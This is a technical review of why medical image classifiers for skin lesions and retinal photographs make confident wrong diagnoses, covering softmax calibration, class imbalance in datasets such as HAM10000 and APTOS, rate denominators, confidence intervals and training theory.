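# High-confidence errors in medical image classifiers: why small, imbalanced datasets produce them and how confidence thresholds expose them

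## Skin and eye image classifiers and what their confidence scores mean

A medical image classifier is a program that assigns a picture of part of the body to one of a fixed list of diagnoses. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with millions of adjustable parameters. Developers set those parameters by running the network on images with known diagnoses and adjusting it slightly after each error. With each diagnosis, the network outputs a confidence between 0 and 1, which looks like the probability that the diagnosis is right. A high-confidence error is a wrong diagnosis with confidence at or above a stated threshold such as 0.9, for example a melanoma (the deadliest skin cancer) labelled a harmless mole at 0.97. Such errors are a particular worry when the training set is small and consists mostly of one condition, as often happens in medicine.

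Much of the research uses dermoscopic images or fundus photographs. A dermoscopic image is a magnified photograph, taken through a dermatoscope, of structures in and just below the outer layer of the skin. A fundus photograph shows the retina at the back of the eye. The modern field began with claims of specialist-level accuracy. *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm* (Gulshan, Peng and colleagues, 2016) reported that a network trained on 128,175 retinal photographs agreed closely with a panel of ophthalmologists about who had diabetic eye disease. About two months later, *Dermatologist–level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks* (Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues, 2017) compared a network with at least 21 dermatologists and found it on a par with them. The remaining difficulties are less about average accuracy. *A comprehensive study of skin lesion segmentation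 and classification* (Babu and Murali, 2026) still lists class imbalance, weak performance on outside datasets and inaccurate estimates of uncertainty among the serious problems of skin lesion analysis.

### From image to confidence

*Confidence—Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (Xu, Arias-Londoño and Godino-Llorente, 2026) uses a common design to classify photographs of skin lesions into seven possible diagnoses. A standard network, ResNet-50, first reduces the pixels to 2,048 numbers called features. The network learns these features during training, without anyone specifying what each should measure, and they end up tracking disease. When Esteva and colleagues projected the 2,048 features of their own network onto a flat map, melanomas clustered in the centre and ordinary moles off to one side.

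Further layers of the network boil the 2,048 features down to 512 numbers and then to seven, one for each diagnosis. These last seven are the logits, raw scores that can take any value, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_7}}$$

where $z_k$ is the logit for diagnosis $k$. The predicted class is the diagnosis with the largest probability, and the confidence is that probability. (Xu and colleagues run the image through 80 slightly different versions of their network and average the results, but most classifiers make a single pass.) A doctor, as Kawahara and Hamarneh (2019), in *Visual Diagnosis of Dermatological Disorders*, point out, generally gives one answer, while a machine gives a whole distribution.

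In a hypothetical example, the logits are 6 for ordinary mole, 2 for melanoma, 1 for benign keratosis, 0 for basal cell carcinoma, and −1, −1.5 and −1.5 for the remaining three classes. Softmax gives 97.1% to mole, 1.8% to melanoma, and about 1% to the other classes combined. Doubling every logit keeps the diagnoses in the same order but raises the confidence in mole to 99.96%. Halving the original logits also keeps the order but lowers the confidence in mole to 74% and raises melanoma to 10%.

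Two classifiers can agree on every patient's diagnosis, and so have the same accuracy, while one reports near-certainty and the other reports doubt. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't measure how certain a classifier was when it was wrong. Engineers can correct a model's confidence separately with temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a single number. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) explains that this changes the model's confidence without changing its accuracy.

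The formula also cannot give "none of these" as an answer, because the seven probabilities add up to one whatever the image shows. The classes in the most widely used skin collection, HAM10000, cover more than 95% of the pigmented lesions seen at the two clinics that supplied it, but the collection leaves out lesions without pigment, including some melanomas. Given a photograph of an unpigmented lesion, the classifier still divides the probability among the seven classes and picks the highest.

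### Calibration and overconfidence

A confidence of 97% can be read as "right 97 times in 100" only after checking it against outcomes. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the usual definition of a calibrated classifier, which is that among predictions made with confidence *p*, a share *p* are correct. Of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, a calibrated classifier should get about 80 right. If only 65 are right, the classifier is overconfident. If 90 are right, it is underconfident, which is inconvenient but rarely dangerous.

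Guo and colleagues compared an older type of network with five layers to a 110-layer ResNet on a standard set of everyday photographs. The older network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. That experiment involved no medical images, but Alptekin, Dalkilic and Isik (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Heterogeneous Multimodal Ensemble for Multi-Class Skin Lesion Diagnosis*, describe the same problem in deep learning models for skin lesions and give it as one reason for clinicians to distrust them.

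Calibration is a property of groups of predictions, so even a perfectly calibrated classifier gets three in every hundred of its 97% predictions wrong. An overconfident classifier gets more of them wrong. Calibration also groups predictions by confidence, regardless of which disease the patient has, so a classifier can be well calibrated over all patients but badly overconfident on those with cancer.

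### What a miss costs

In skin lesion diagnosis, calling a cancer benign is much more harmful than calling a mole a cancer. Melanoma accounts for fewer than 5% of skin cancers in the United States but about three quarters of skin cancer deaths, according to Esteva and colleagues, who put estimated five-year survival at over 99% when doctors detect it at its earliest stage and about 14% at its latest. An early melanoma is often curable by cutting it out. Alptekin and colleagues cite 331,000 new melanoma cases and 57,000 deaths worldwide in 2022. Calling a mole a cancer usually leads to a biopsy, which can also cause harm. Kawahara and Hamarneh cite a study in which 29% of patients had complications after a biopsy, mainly infections.

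The eye classifiers screen for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the small blood vessels of the retina that affects about 28.5% of Americans with diabetes. According to Google Research's *Deep Learning for Detection of Diabetic Eye Disease*, doctors can treat the disease if they catch it early, but otherwise it can lead to irreversible blindness. Graders rate each photograph as none, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative, and the grade determines the follow-up. Under most guidelines, Gulshan and colleagues write, people with no or mild retinopathy come back in a year, people with moderate disease in six months, and people with severe or worse disease see an ophthalmologist within weeks to months. "Referable" retinopathy means moderate or worse disease, or macular edema, a related swelling at the centre of the retina. The serious mistake is to classify a patient with referable disease as healthy,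 because that patient is then told to come back in a year.

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that a classifier flags, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it clears. Developers can trade one for the other by moving the decision threshold, the disease score above which a case counts as positive. Gulshan and colleagues reported results at two thresholds on a validation set of American screening photographs, with 683 referable cases among 8,788 gradable images. The stricter threshold gave 90.3% sensitivity and 98.1% specificity, or roughly 66 missed cases and 154 false alarms. The looser one gave 97.5% sensitivity and 93.4% specificity, or about 17 missed cases and 535 false alarms. The team chose the looser threshold because high sensitivity matters most in a screening tool.

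The decision threshold is different from a confidence threshold, and the difference matters when a classifier misses disease. Suppose a classifier can only answer referable or healthy, and it gives a diseased eye a disease score of 0.3. With the decision threshold at 0.5, it calls the eye healthy with a confidence of only 0.7. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 catches the disease. If the eye's score were 0.03, the classifier would still call it healthy at the lower threshold, with a confidence of 0.97.

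Confidence also affects what happens to the patient after an error. Guo and colleagues recommend that a diagnostic network hand over to human doctors when its confidence is low, which is known as deferral. Under deferral, a melanoma labelled "mole" at 55% goes to a dermatologist, who may well recognise it, while one labelled "mole" at 97% is not reviewed by anyone. In the reader study by Esteva and colleagues, dermatologists chose for each lesion whether to biopsy or treat it or to reassure the patient, and a confident "benign" label favours reassurance. Xu and colleagues similarly sort predictions into accurate or inaccurate and certain or uncertain, and describe the inaccurate and certain ones as the high-risk group. Even when a doctor does see the image, the classifier's confidence may influence the doctor's judgement, an effect that experiments with clinicians address directly.

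### How small and how imbalanced

Much skin lesion research uses HAM10000, a collection of 10,015 dermoscopic images that Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler assembled from a Vienna hospital department and an Australian skin cancer practice (*The HAM10000 dataset*, 2018). It contains fewer distinct lesions than images, because many lesions appear several times at different magnifications or angles. If one picture of a lesion is in the training set and another is in the test set, the test partly measures how well the model memorized that lesion. Xu and colleagues therefore removed the repeats, which left 7,470 images, and set aside about a tenth of them for testing.

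| Diagnosis | All images | After removing repeats | Of which test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mole (melanocytic nevus) | 6,705 | 5,403 | 541 |
| Benign keratosis | 1,099 | 727 | 74 |
| Melanoma | 1,113 | 614 | 62 |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 514 | 327 | 34 |
| Actinic keratosis and Bowen's disease | 327 | 228 | 24 |
| Vascular lesion | 142 | 98 | 11 |
| Dermatofibroma (a benign growth) | 115 | 73 | 8 |
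| Total | 10,015 | 7,470 | 754 |

Removing repeats makes the imbalance worse. Melanomas fall by 45% and moles by 19%, so the share of moles rises from 67% to 72.3%, with 74 moles for each dermatofibroma. Other skin image collections are also skewed toward moles. Early in 2018 the archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), the standard public source, held 13,786 dermoscopic images, of which 11,861 were moles and seven were dermatofibromas. The ISIC 2019 challenge set, which includes HAM10000, is larger, with 25,331 images in eight classes.

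The usual small collection of eye photographs is APTOS 2019, from a competition run by the Asia Pacific Tele-Ophthalmology Society with images from Aravind Eye Hospital in India. It has 5,590 images, but only the 3,662 training images have public labels, according to *Domain Adaptive Diabetic Retinopathy Grading with Model Absence and Flowing Data* (2024). EyePACS, an American screening programme, supplied a much larger collection of 88,702 photographs, according to *M-IDoL* (2026). Its labelled training set has 35,126 photographs, and *Diffusion-augmented contrastive learning for diabetic retinopathy severity classification* gives their grades.

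| Grade | APTOS 2019 | EyePACS, labelled training part |
|---|---|---|
| No retinopathy | 1,805 (49%) | 25,810 (73%) |
| Mild | 370 | 2,443 |
| Moderate | 999 | 5,292 |
| Severe | 193 | 873 |
| Proliferative | 295 | 708 |
| Total | 3,662 | 35,126 |

Small size and class imbalance are separate problems, as the two columns show. EyePACS is more imbalanced than APTOS, with 4.5% of its images in the two worst grades against 13%, but it has more than four times as many severe cases to learn from. The proportions in a training set also don't have to match those in the clinic. Gulshan and colleagues deliberately oversampled abnormal photographs, so 28.1% of their development images showed referable disease. In the American validation set, where they did not adjust the proportions, the prevalence of referable disease was 7.8%, and 1.7% of the images showed severe or proliferative retinopathy.

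Class imbalance also makes plain accuracy misleadingly high. On the de-duplicated HAM10000, a classifier that ignored the image and always output "mole" with 72.3% confidence would be 72.3% accurate. It would be perfectly calibrated over the collection as a whole, because its confidence would match its accuracy, but it would miss every melanoma. It would also make no errors above 0.9 confidence, because it would never report confidence that high, so a count of such errors should be reported with sensitivity.

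Balanced accuracy, the average of the sensitivities for each class, does expose this classifier, which scores only 14% (one in seven). Real networks show a smaller gap between accuracy and balanced accuracy. The baseline network of Xu and colleagues reached 81% accuracy and 64% balanced accuracy on the skin images, even though they had weighted the training to give rare classes more influence. Balanced accuracy still counts a melanoma missed with 51% confidence the same as one missed with 99% confidence.

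Having few examples of a lesion type makes a classifier harder to test as well as to train. With 62 melanomas in the test set, one case changes the measured sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points, and with eight dermatofibromas, one case changes it by 12.5. Even if a classifier gave none of the 62 melanomas a confident wrong label, the 95% upper bound on its true rate of confident misses would be almost 5%.

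## Counting errors above a confidence threshold

The number of high-confidence errors depends on the confidence threshold, τ (tau), and on the size of the test set, so researchers convert the count to a rate before comparing classifiers. They use different denominators, and the same classifier can look safe or dangerous depending on the choice.

### Four rates from one count

Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 images of skin lesions, 900 benign and 100 malignant. It misclassifies 80 of the benign lesions and 40 of the malignant ones, for a total of 120 errors and an accuracy of 88%. Of its 1,000 predictions, 600 exceed a confidence threshold of 0.9.

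| True diagnosis | Called benign at 0.9 or more | Called malignant at 0.9 or more | Confidence below 0.9 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 540 | 10 | 350 | 900 |
| Malignant | 20 | 30 | 50 | 100 |

The 30 high-confidence errors are the 20 cancers called benign and the 10 benign lesions called malignant. Let $E_\tau$ be the number of high-confidence errors, $M_\tau$ the number of diseased cases among them that the classifier calls healthy, and $A_\tau$ the number of all predictions at or above the threshold, right or wrong. The whole test set has $N$ cases, $E$ errors and $D$ diseased cases. Then

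$$\text{share of errors above the threshold} = \frac{E_\tau}{E} \qquad \text{high-confidence errors per case} = \frac{E_\tau}{N}$$

$$\text{error rate above the threshold} = \frac{E_\tau}{A_\tau} \qquad \text{confident miss rate} = \frac{M_\tau}{D}$$

The next table shows these calculations. Its last column applies the same classifier to a population where only 10 lesions in 1,000 are malignant, assuming it performs the same on each kind of lesion as before.

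| Rate | 100 malignant in 1,000 | 10 malignant in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of errors above the threshold | 30 of 120 = 25% | 13 of 92 = 14% |
| High-confidence errors per case | 30 of 1,000 = 3% | 13 of 1,000 = 1.3% |
| Error rate above the threshold | 30 of 600 = 5% | 13 of 610 = 2.1% |
| Confident miss rate | 20 of 100 = 20% | 2 of 10 = 20% |

The classifier gives one in five cancers a confident negative result, even though only 5% of its confident predictions are wrong. That 5% is the error rate that matters to a patient who already has a confident result, and it is half the maximum of 10% expected from a calibrated classifier when it reports a confidence of 0.9 or more.

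Both figures can hold because most of the confident predictions are benign. Of the 560 confident benign predictions, 20 (3.6%) are wrong, compared with 10 of the 40 confident malignant predictions (25%). By the 10% rule, the classifier is overconfident when it predicts cancer but acceptable when it predicts a benign lesion. However, because benign lesions are so common, the same rule would allow up to 56 missed cancers among the 560 benign predictions, which is more than half of all the cancers in the test set.

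The dilution gets stronger as the disease gets rarer. In the population with 10 malignant lesions, three of the four rates fall by about half, although the classifier is unchanged. The confident miss rate stays at 20%. The confident malignant calls become mostly false alarms, with 11 of 14 wrong.

High-confidence errors per case equal coverage (the share of predictions that reach the threshold) times the error rate above the threshold (60% × 5% = 3%). They also equal the overall error rate times the share of errors above the threshold (12% × 25% = 3%). A reader who finds two of these figures in a paper can often work out a missing one. Papers should report coverage with the other rates to show whether a classifier scores well only because it rarely reaches 0.9 confidence.

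### What researchers divide by

Research on deferral usually reports selective risk, which is the error rate above the threshold. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, define it as the number of errors among accepted predictions divided by the number of accepted predictions. They think it suits a conversation with one patient whose prediction the system has already accepted. To compare whole systems, they prefer generalized risk, which divides the same errors by the number of all cases, including those the system would hand to a doctor. They prefer it because a patient arriving at the clinic does not yet know whether the system will accept the case.

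In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) gave three chatbots 60 contract-law cases and asked for a verdict and a confidence from 1 to 10 on each. Their "High-Confidence Error Rate" is the number of wrong verdicts with a confidence of 9 or 10, divided by all 60 cases. They present the metric as new, but it is generalized risk at a single threshold. Many readers will misread the name as the share of confident answers that were wrong.

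The rate of high-confidence errors depends heavily on the denominator. *MedJev* (2026), a medical image model whose 36,286 test cases include HAM10000 images, is right on 62.33% of all cases and on 92.67% of the most confident 14.4%. It therefore makes about 13,700 errors overall, including about 380 among its 5,200 most confident predictions. Those 380 errors are 7.3% of the predictions above the threshold, 1.1% of all cases, and 2.8% of all errors. These totals do not separate diseased from healthy patients, so they cannot be used to calculate a confident miss rate.

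### Expected calibration error and the rare class

Most papers that discuss confidence report expected calibration error (ECE) instead of a count. The evaluator sorts the predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, often 15 of equal width, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct predictions:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

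Here $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$, $n$ is the total, and acc and conf are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. A perfectly calibrated classifier scores zero.

If the 600 confident predictions in the worked example form a single bin, with an average confidence of 0.95 for both benign and malignant images, the bin adds nothing to the ECE, because the classifier gets 570 of the 600 right, or 95%. But it is right on 98.2% of the 550 benign images and only 60% of the 50 malignant ones. That is 17.5 more correct answers than a confidence of 0.95 implies on benign images, and 17.5 fewer on malignant ones. These differences cancel because the formula pools the two groups before taking the absolute difference.

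Computing the error class by class avoids the cancellation. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner, 2026) did this for models that detect 25 conditions in intensive-care patients from chest X-rays and health records. The overall ECE was low even though the models were systematically overconfident, especially on conditions with few examples. The paper defines class-wise error by grouping cases by predicted class, but its estimation formula groups them by true label. In the worked example, the confident malignant predictions are right 75% of the time, 20 points below 0.95, whereas the confident predictions on truly malignant images are right 60% of the time, 35 points below. Only grouping by prediction strictly tests calibration, because the true class is not available when the classifier assigns its confidence. Grouping by true label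 is closer to what a patient with cancer would want to know.

In the same study, the model that deferred best did not have the lowest ECE, which is a reason not to choose a model by its ECE. Lechuga López and colleagues measured how well the models ranked patients with a condition above patients without it, first on everyone and then as the models deferred more of their uncertain cases. The average ranking score of the main combined model fell from 0.739 to 0.705 under deferral, when it should have risen. Giving rare conditions more weight in training raised the score under deferral to 0.764 but more than doubled the ECE. The size of the gain is uncertain because the scores had standard deviations of about 0.1.

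A rare disease also directly shrinks the measured calibration error. Matsubara, Tax and colleagues (2023), in *TCE*, discuss the two-class version of ECE, which bins the score for the disease instead of the confidence in the predicted class. If half the patients in a bin have the disease and the classifier's average score is 0.49, the difference is 0.01. If one patient in a hundred has it and the average score is 0.0001, the difference is 0.0099, slightly smaller, although the classifier now understates the risk a hundredfold. When a disease is rare, most scores also fall in the lowest bin, leaving too few in the other bins to estimate their disease rates reliably. The paper's alternative measure tests each prediction statistically and reports the percentage that differ significantly from the observed rate in their bin.

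A classifier can get good ECE and Brier scores without ever flagging most of the findings it is tested on. *MIRROR* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.018 and a Brier score of 0.0453 for a chest X-ray classifier tested on 14 findings, most of them present in fewer than 5% of images. The classifier never flagged 11 of the 14. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). A program that ignores the image and always outputs the prevalence $p$ gets a Brier score of $p(1-p)$, which averages 0.0472 over the 14 findings, so the classifier improved on it by 4%. That program would also have an ECE of zero, lower than the classifier's.

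### Temperature scaling moves the threshold

Developers usually choose the temperature $T$, the number that divides the logits in temperature scaling, on held-out images so that the confidences fit the outcomes better. With two classes, a confidence $p$ becomes

$$p' = \frac{p^{1/T}}{p^{1/T} + (1-p)^{1/T}}$$

At $T = 2$, a confidence of 0.95 drops to 0.81. A prediction needs a confidence of 0.988 before scaling to reach 0.9 after it, so errors between 0.9 and 0.988 are no longer counted, although no diagnosis changes. If the 20 confidently missed cancers in the worked example all fell in that range, the confident miss rate would drop from 20% to zero, but the classifier would still miss 40 of the 100 cancers.

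If a clinic defers every prediction below 0.9 to a doctor, the drop means that the doctor would now see those 20 cancers, along with every correct prediction in the same range. The clinic could have had the same result without scaling by raising its threshold from 0.9 to 0.988. So comparing a temperature-scaled model with an unscaled one at 0.9 means comparing them at two different thresholds. A training method that lowers the count at 0.9 may likewise have only lowered every confidence.

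With more than two classes, temperature scaling can change which predictions are the most confident. For example, a seven-class network might give two images the same top probability of 0.9, with the remaining 0.1 going to one other diagnosis for the first image and split equally among the other six for the second. At $T = 2$, the top probability falls to 0.75 for the first image and 0.55 for the second.

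### Two classes, seven classes and a sweep of thresholds

How hard it is to reach a confidence of 0.9 depends on the number of classes. The lowest possible confidence is 0.5 with two classes and 0.14 with seven. To reach 0.9, the highest logit must be 2.2 above the other logit in a two-class classifier, and 4.0 above the other six in a seven-class classifier if those six are equal. A seven-class classifier will therefore tend to report fewer predictions above 0.9, and fewer errors among them, than a two-class classifier that extracts as much information from the image.

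The number of classes also changes which missed cancers count as confident. Suppose a seven-class network classifies an image of a melanoma and assigns 0.55 to ordinary mole, 0.40 to benign keratosis, 0.03 to melanoma and 0.02 to the other four classes combined. Its confidence is 0.55, far below the threshold, so the case is not counted. But mole and keratosis lead to the same advice for the patient, and their combined probability is 0.95. To measure the confident miss rate of such a network, an evaluator should add the probabilities of the benign classes before applying the threshold.

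No single threshold solves these problems, but reporting results at several shows more. The simplest way is a table of error counts and coverage at thresholds of, say, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) recommends averaging the error rate above the threshold over every possible threshold, which gives the area under the risk-coverage curve. In the paper's benchmark, plain softmax confidence performed best overall, ahead of more elaborate confidence scores.

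Two years later Traub and colleagues, including Jaeger and Lüth, argued that this average gives too much weight to the most confident errors. Very few predictions lie above a strict threshold, so one error there raises the error rate steeply. In a test of 1,000 cases, the single most confident prediction, if wrong, adds about eleven times as much to the average as an error in the middle of the ranking. If the evaluator divides the errors above each threshold by all 1,000 cases instead, it adds twice as much. This change substantially altered the ranking of methods on five of the six datasets they tried.

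Someone worried about melanoma might want confident errors to count heavily, but the older average weights errors only by confidence rank, so a confident false alarm counts as much as a confident miss. Traub and colleagues designed their average to accept other measures of error, such as ones that adjust for class imbalance. An average over all thresholds is for comparing methods, but a clinic has to work at one threshold and needs the four rates there.

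### How uncertain a small count is

High-confidence misses of a rare disease are a small number of events in a small group of patients, so chance affects them strongly. Statisticians express this with a 95% confidence interval, which has nothing to do with the classifier's confidence. It is a range calculated so that, over many repeated tests, 95% of such ranges would contain the true rate. For a proportion $\hat p$ observed in $n$ cases, the Wilson interval is

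$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

The confident miss rate in the worked example, 20 of 100, has an interval of about 13% to 29%. With the same rate in a test set of ten cancers, 2 of 10, the interval is about 6% to 51%. The error rate above the threshold is based on 600 predictions, so its interval is only 3.5% to 7.0%. Because this error rate is both more reassuring and more precise than the confident miss rate, it is tempting to report it alone.

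The Wald interval, a simpler textbook formula, is unreliable for samples this small. For 2 of 10 it gives a range from −5% to 45%. For 0 of 10 it gives 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that ten patients are enough to rule out confident misses, while Wilson's formula gives 0% to 28%. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (André, Heitz and colleagues, 2026) compared interval methods on 24 medical imaging tasks and found that a reliable interval needed from a few dozen to several thousand cases, depending on the measure and the task.

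The width of an interval shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so halving it takes four times as many cases. On the HAM10000 test set that Xu and colleagues used, which has 62 melanomas, 12 confident misses would give a rate of 19% and an interval of 11% to 31%. Halving that interval would require about 250 test melanomas. That is 40% of the 614 melanomas in the collection after removing repeats, and the developers could no longer train on them. The formula also assumes that cases are independent. If several images show the same lesion, the interval is too narrow.

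### Published counts

None of the skin or eye studies here reports the number of errors above a confidence threshold, so the examples come from studies of law, plants and knees.

| Study | Threshold | Cases | Errors | High-confidence errors | Share of errors | Per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John and colleagues, ChatGPT | 9 of 10 | 60 | 7 | 4 | 57% | 6.7% |
| John and colleagues, Perplexity | 9 of 10 | 60 | 14 | 9 | 64% | 15.0% |
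| John and colleagues, Meta AI | 9 of 10 | 60 | 19 | 19 | 100% | 31.7% |
| Plant-disease model | 0.95 | 16,363 | 252 | 82 | 33% | 0.50% |
| Plant-disease model | 0.99 | 16,363 | 252 | 18 | 7% | 0.11% |
| Plant-disease model | 0.999 | 16,363 | 252 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Knee X-ray model | 0.80 | 1,957 | about 119 | 16 | 13% | 0.8% |

In the legal audit, the share of errors above the threshold is more striking than the rate that John and colleagues emphasize. All 19 of Meta AI's wrong verdicts came with a confidence of 9 or 10, so a lawyer who checked only the hesitant answers would have caught none of them. The differences between systems are less certain, because the Wilson intervals for errors per case overlap (3% to 16% for ChatGPT and 8% to 26% for Perplexity). The chatbots also generated their confidence scores on request, so the scores are not softmax outputs. John and colleagues add that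 their prompt, which demanded a definitive verdict from a "Senior Jurist", may have raised the scores.

The plant-disease counts come from *CropCop* (Ahmed and Abbas, 2026), a classifier with 120 classes and an accuracy of 98.46%. At a confidence threshold of 0.95, a third of all its errors count as high-confidence, although its ECE is only 1.58%. Raising the threshold to 0.99 removes more than three quarters of these high-confidence errors, and raising it to 0.999 removes the rest. Ahmed and Abbas caution against comparing these counts with those of their larger reference model without allowing for that model's temperature scaling.

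When the model classified about 95% of the images itself and deferred the rest, the deferred images contained 201 of the 252 errors. Deferring a further 15% of the images caught only nine more. The other 42 errors were among the most confident 80% of predictions, and a modestly higher threshold would not have caught them.

*An explainable ResNet50-BiLSTM-attention framework with spatial token modeling and imbalance-aware learning* (Raza, Abbas and Hanif, 2026) describes a model that grades knee arthritis from X-rays. The model's average confidence was 0.931 when it was right and 0.642 when it was wrong. *Histo-MExNet* (2026) reports the same kind of average, called "Wrong Confidence", for a model for breast tissue slides. This average is easy to read and needs no threshold, but it can obscure high-confidence errors. The knee model made 16 errors with confidence above 0.80, even though its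 average confidence when wrong was only 0.642.

Those 16 errors had a mean confidence of 0.835 and a standard deviation of 0.032, so at most three of them can have reached 0.9. With a threshold of 0.9, the same model would have appeared to make almost no confident errors. Adjacent grades of arthritis are hard to tell apart, so some labels may be wrong, and the count includes any errors that result. The article also warrants some caution because it still contains drafting instructions, including one to leave the expert-review results blank if no review is available.

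In eye imaging, the closest thing to a count of high-confidence errors comes from a study of optical coherence tomography, which produces cross-sectional scans of the retina. In *CNN-Based Retinal OCT Classification*, Sherifi, Halili and Kasa-Halili (2026) trained a four-class network that made 543 errors on 10,933 test images. They plotted the confidence of the errors and found some between 0.5 and 0.8, but they did not report how many exceeded any threshold or analyse calibration. They also showed four misclassified scans of choroidal neovascularisation, an abnormal growth of blood vessels under the retina, where the network's confidence in the wrong answer was 0.938, 0.732, 0.568 and 0.541. One of the four is above 0.9, but the Wilson interval for that proportion would be 5% to 70% even if the four were a random sample. They were not, because all four came from the first few batches of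 a test set sorted by disease.

The table of errors from Sherifi and colleagues limits how high the confident miss rate can be. The network called 49 of 5,794 diseased scans normal, or 0.8%, so the rate cannot exceed that at any threshold. The scan with a confidence of 0.938 is a high-confidence error but not a confident miss, because the network mistook one disease for another. The number of errors above a threshold also depends on training, which here used label smoothing. This sets the training target for the correct class slightly below 1, in this case at 0.9625. The network's confidence never rose above about 0.98, so a count at 0.99 would have been zero however many errors it made.

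For skin lesions, Hasan and Rifat (2025) come closest to counting errors above a confidence threshold, in *Hybrid Ensemble of Segmentation-Assisted Classification and GBDT for Skin Cancer Detection*. They used the ISIC 2024 collection of 401,059 small crops from whole-body photographs, 393 of which show a malignant lesion. Their model gives each lesion a malignancy score from 0 to 1 and calls it malignant at 0.5 or above. When they plotted the scores of the correct and incorrect malignant calls, the incorrect ones were bunched just above 0.5. They concluded that most errors were "soft errors" that a better threshold or calibration might remove.

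That conclusion holds only for false alarms, because the plot leaves out every lesion scored below 0.5, including the missed cancers. A score near zero is a confident benign prediction, though Hasan and Rifat call the malignancy score "confidence", which makes a low score look like uncertainty. When the lesion is malignant, that prediction is a high-confidence error, like the diseased eye scored at 0.03. Their second plot, which covers all lesions, shows the benign ones in a sharp spike near zero and the malignant ones spread over the whole range, many of them below 0.5. They interpret the spread as uncertainty about malignant lesions, which is true of the scores near the middle but not of those near zero.

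They give no counts, but their description allows a rough estimate. If the malignant scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, about 39 of the 393 cancers would score 0.1 or less, so the classifier would miss 10% of cancers with at least 0.9 confidence. It would also call nearly all of the 400,666 benign lesions benign with that much confidence, so only about one in 10,000 of its confident benign calls would be wrong.

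## Theory: why few and unequal examples produce confident mistakes

A classifier's diagnoses and confidence come from the same logits, so training determines both. Most theory studies simplified classifiers with two classes and one layer of weights, whose confidence errors can be calculated exactly. Almost every image network ends with such a layer, which turns features into logits. The results are therefore relevant to skin and eye classifiers, although real photographs meet the assumptions only roughly.

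### Training keeps rewarding larger logits

Most image classifiers train on the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct diagnosis. With two classes, the loss depends only on the margin $m$, the logit of the correct class minus the logit of the other:

$$\text{loss} = \ln(1+e^{-m}) \qquad \text{probability of the correct class} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

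A classifier that diagnoses a training image correctly with a margin of 2 has a confidence of 0.88 and a loss of 0.127 on that image. Doubling the weights of the last layer raises the margin to 4 and the confidence to 0.98, which cuts the loss to 0.018. No diagnosis changes, but the loss falls by 86%, so training keeps increasing the weights.

Doubling the weights also doubles the logits of images that the network gets wrong. A margin of −2 becomes −4, and the confidence in the wrong diagnosis rises from 0.88 to 0.98. If the image is in the training set, its loss rises by 1.89, which cancels the reduction in loss on 17 correctly classified images with a margin of 2. Training errors therefore limit how large the weights grow. Once the network classifies every training image correctly, this limit disappears, because errors on new images have no influence on training. A network with millions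 of weights can easily reach that point when it has only a few thousand images to fit.

Statisticians call training data linearly separable if some weighted sum of the features puts every case on the correct side of a boundary. With at least as many independent features as images, this is possible for any labels at all, even random ones. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved what happens when gradient descent, the standard step-by-step method of reducing a loss, trains a linear classifier on such data. The loss has no minimum at any finite weights. After $t$ steps the weights are

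$$\mathbf{w}(t) = \hat{\mathbf{w}}\,\ln t + \boldsymbol{\rho}(t)$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{w}}$ points in the maximum-margin direction, the one that leaves the widest gap between the boundary and the nearest training cases. The remainder $\boldsymbol{\rho}(t)$ stays bounded for almost all datasets. The logits therefore grow without limit but slowly, and after a million steps they are about twice as large as after a thousand.

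The direction of the weights also settles slowly, even more slowly than the loss falls. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on deep learning theory, describes late training as mostly lengthening the weights while gradually turning them towards the maximum margin. Because this turning can improve accuracy on new images, engineers have a reason to keep training after the classifier stops making errors on the training set. Soudry and colleagues point out that further training can help even while the loss on held-out images is rising. It can therefore inflate the classifier's confidence while improving its diagnoses.

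How much harm this does depends on how clearly the features determine the diagnosis. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) studies problems where the features outnumber the training cases and leave real doubt about the label, as an ambiguous lesion does. If gradient descent runs to convergence, its calibration error stays above a positive constant and its expected loss on new cases goes to infinity. If training stops at the right moment, the calibration error shrinks to zero as the number of cases grows. The right moment in the proof depends on the true weights, which are unknown in practice, so the result shows only that a good stopping point exists. Stopping early has a similar effect to weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

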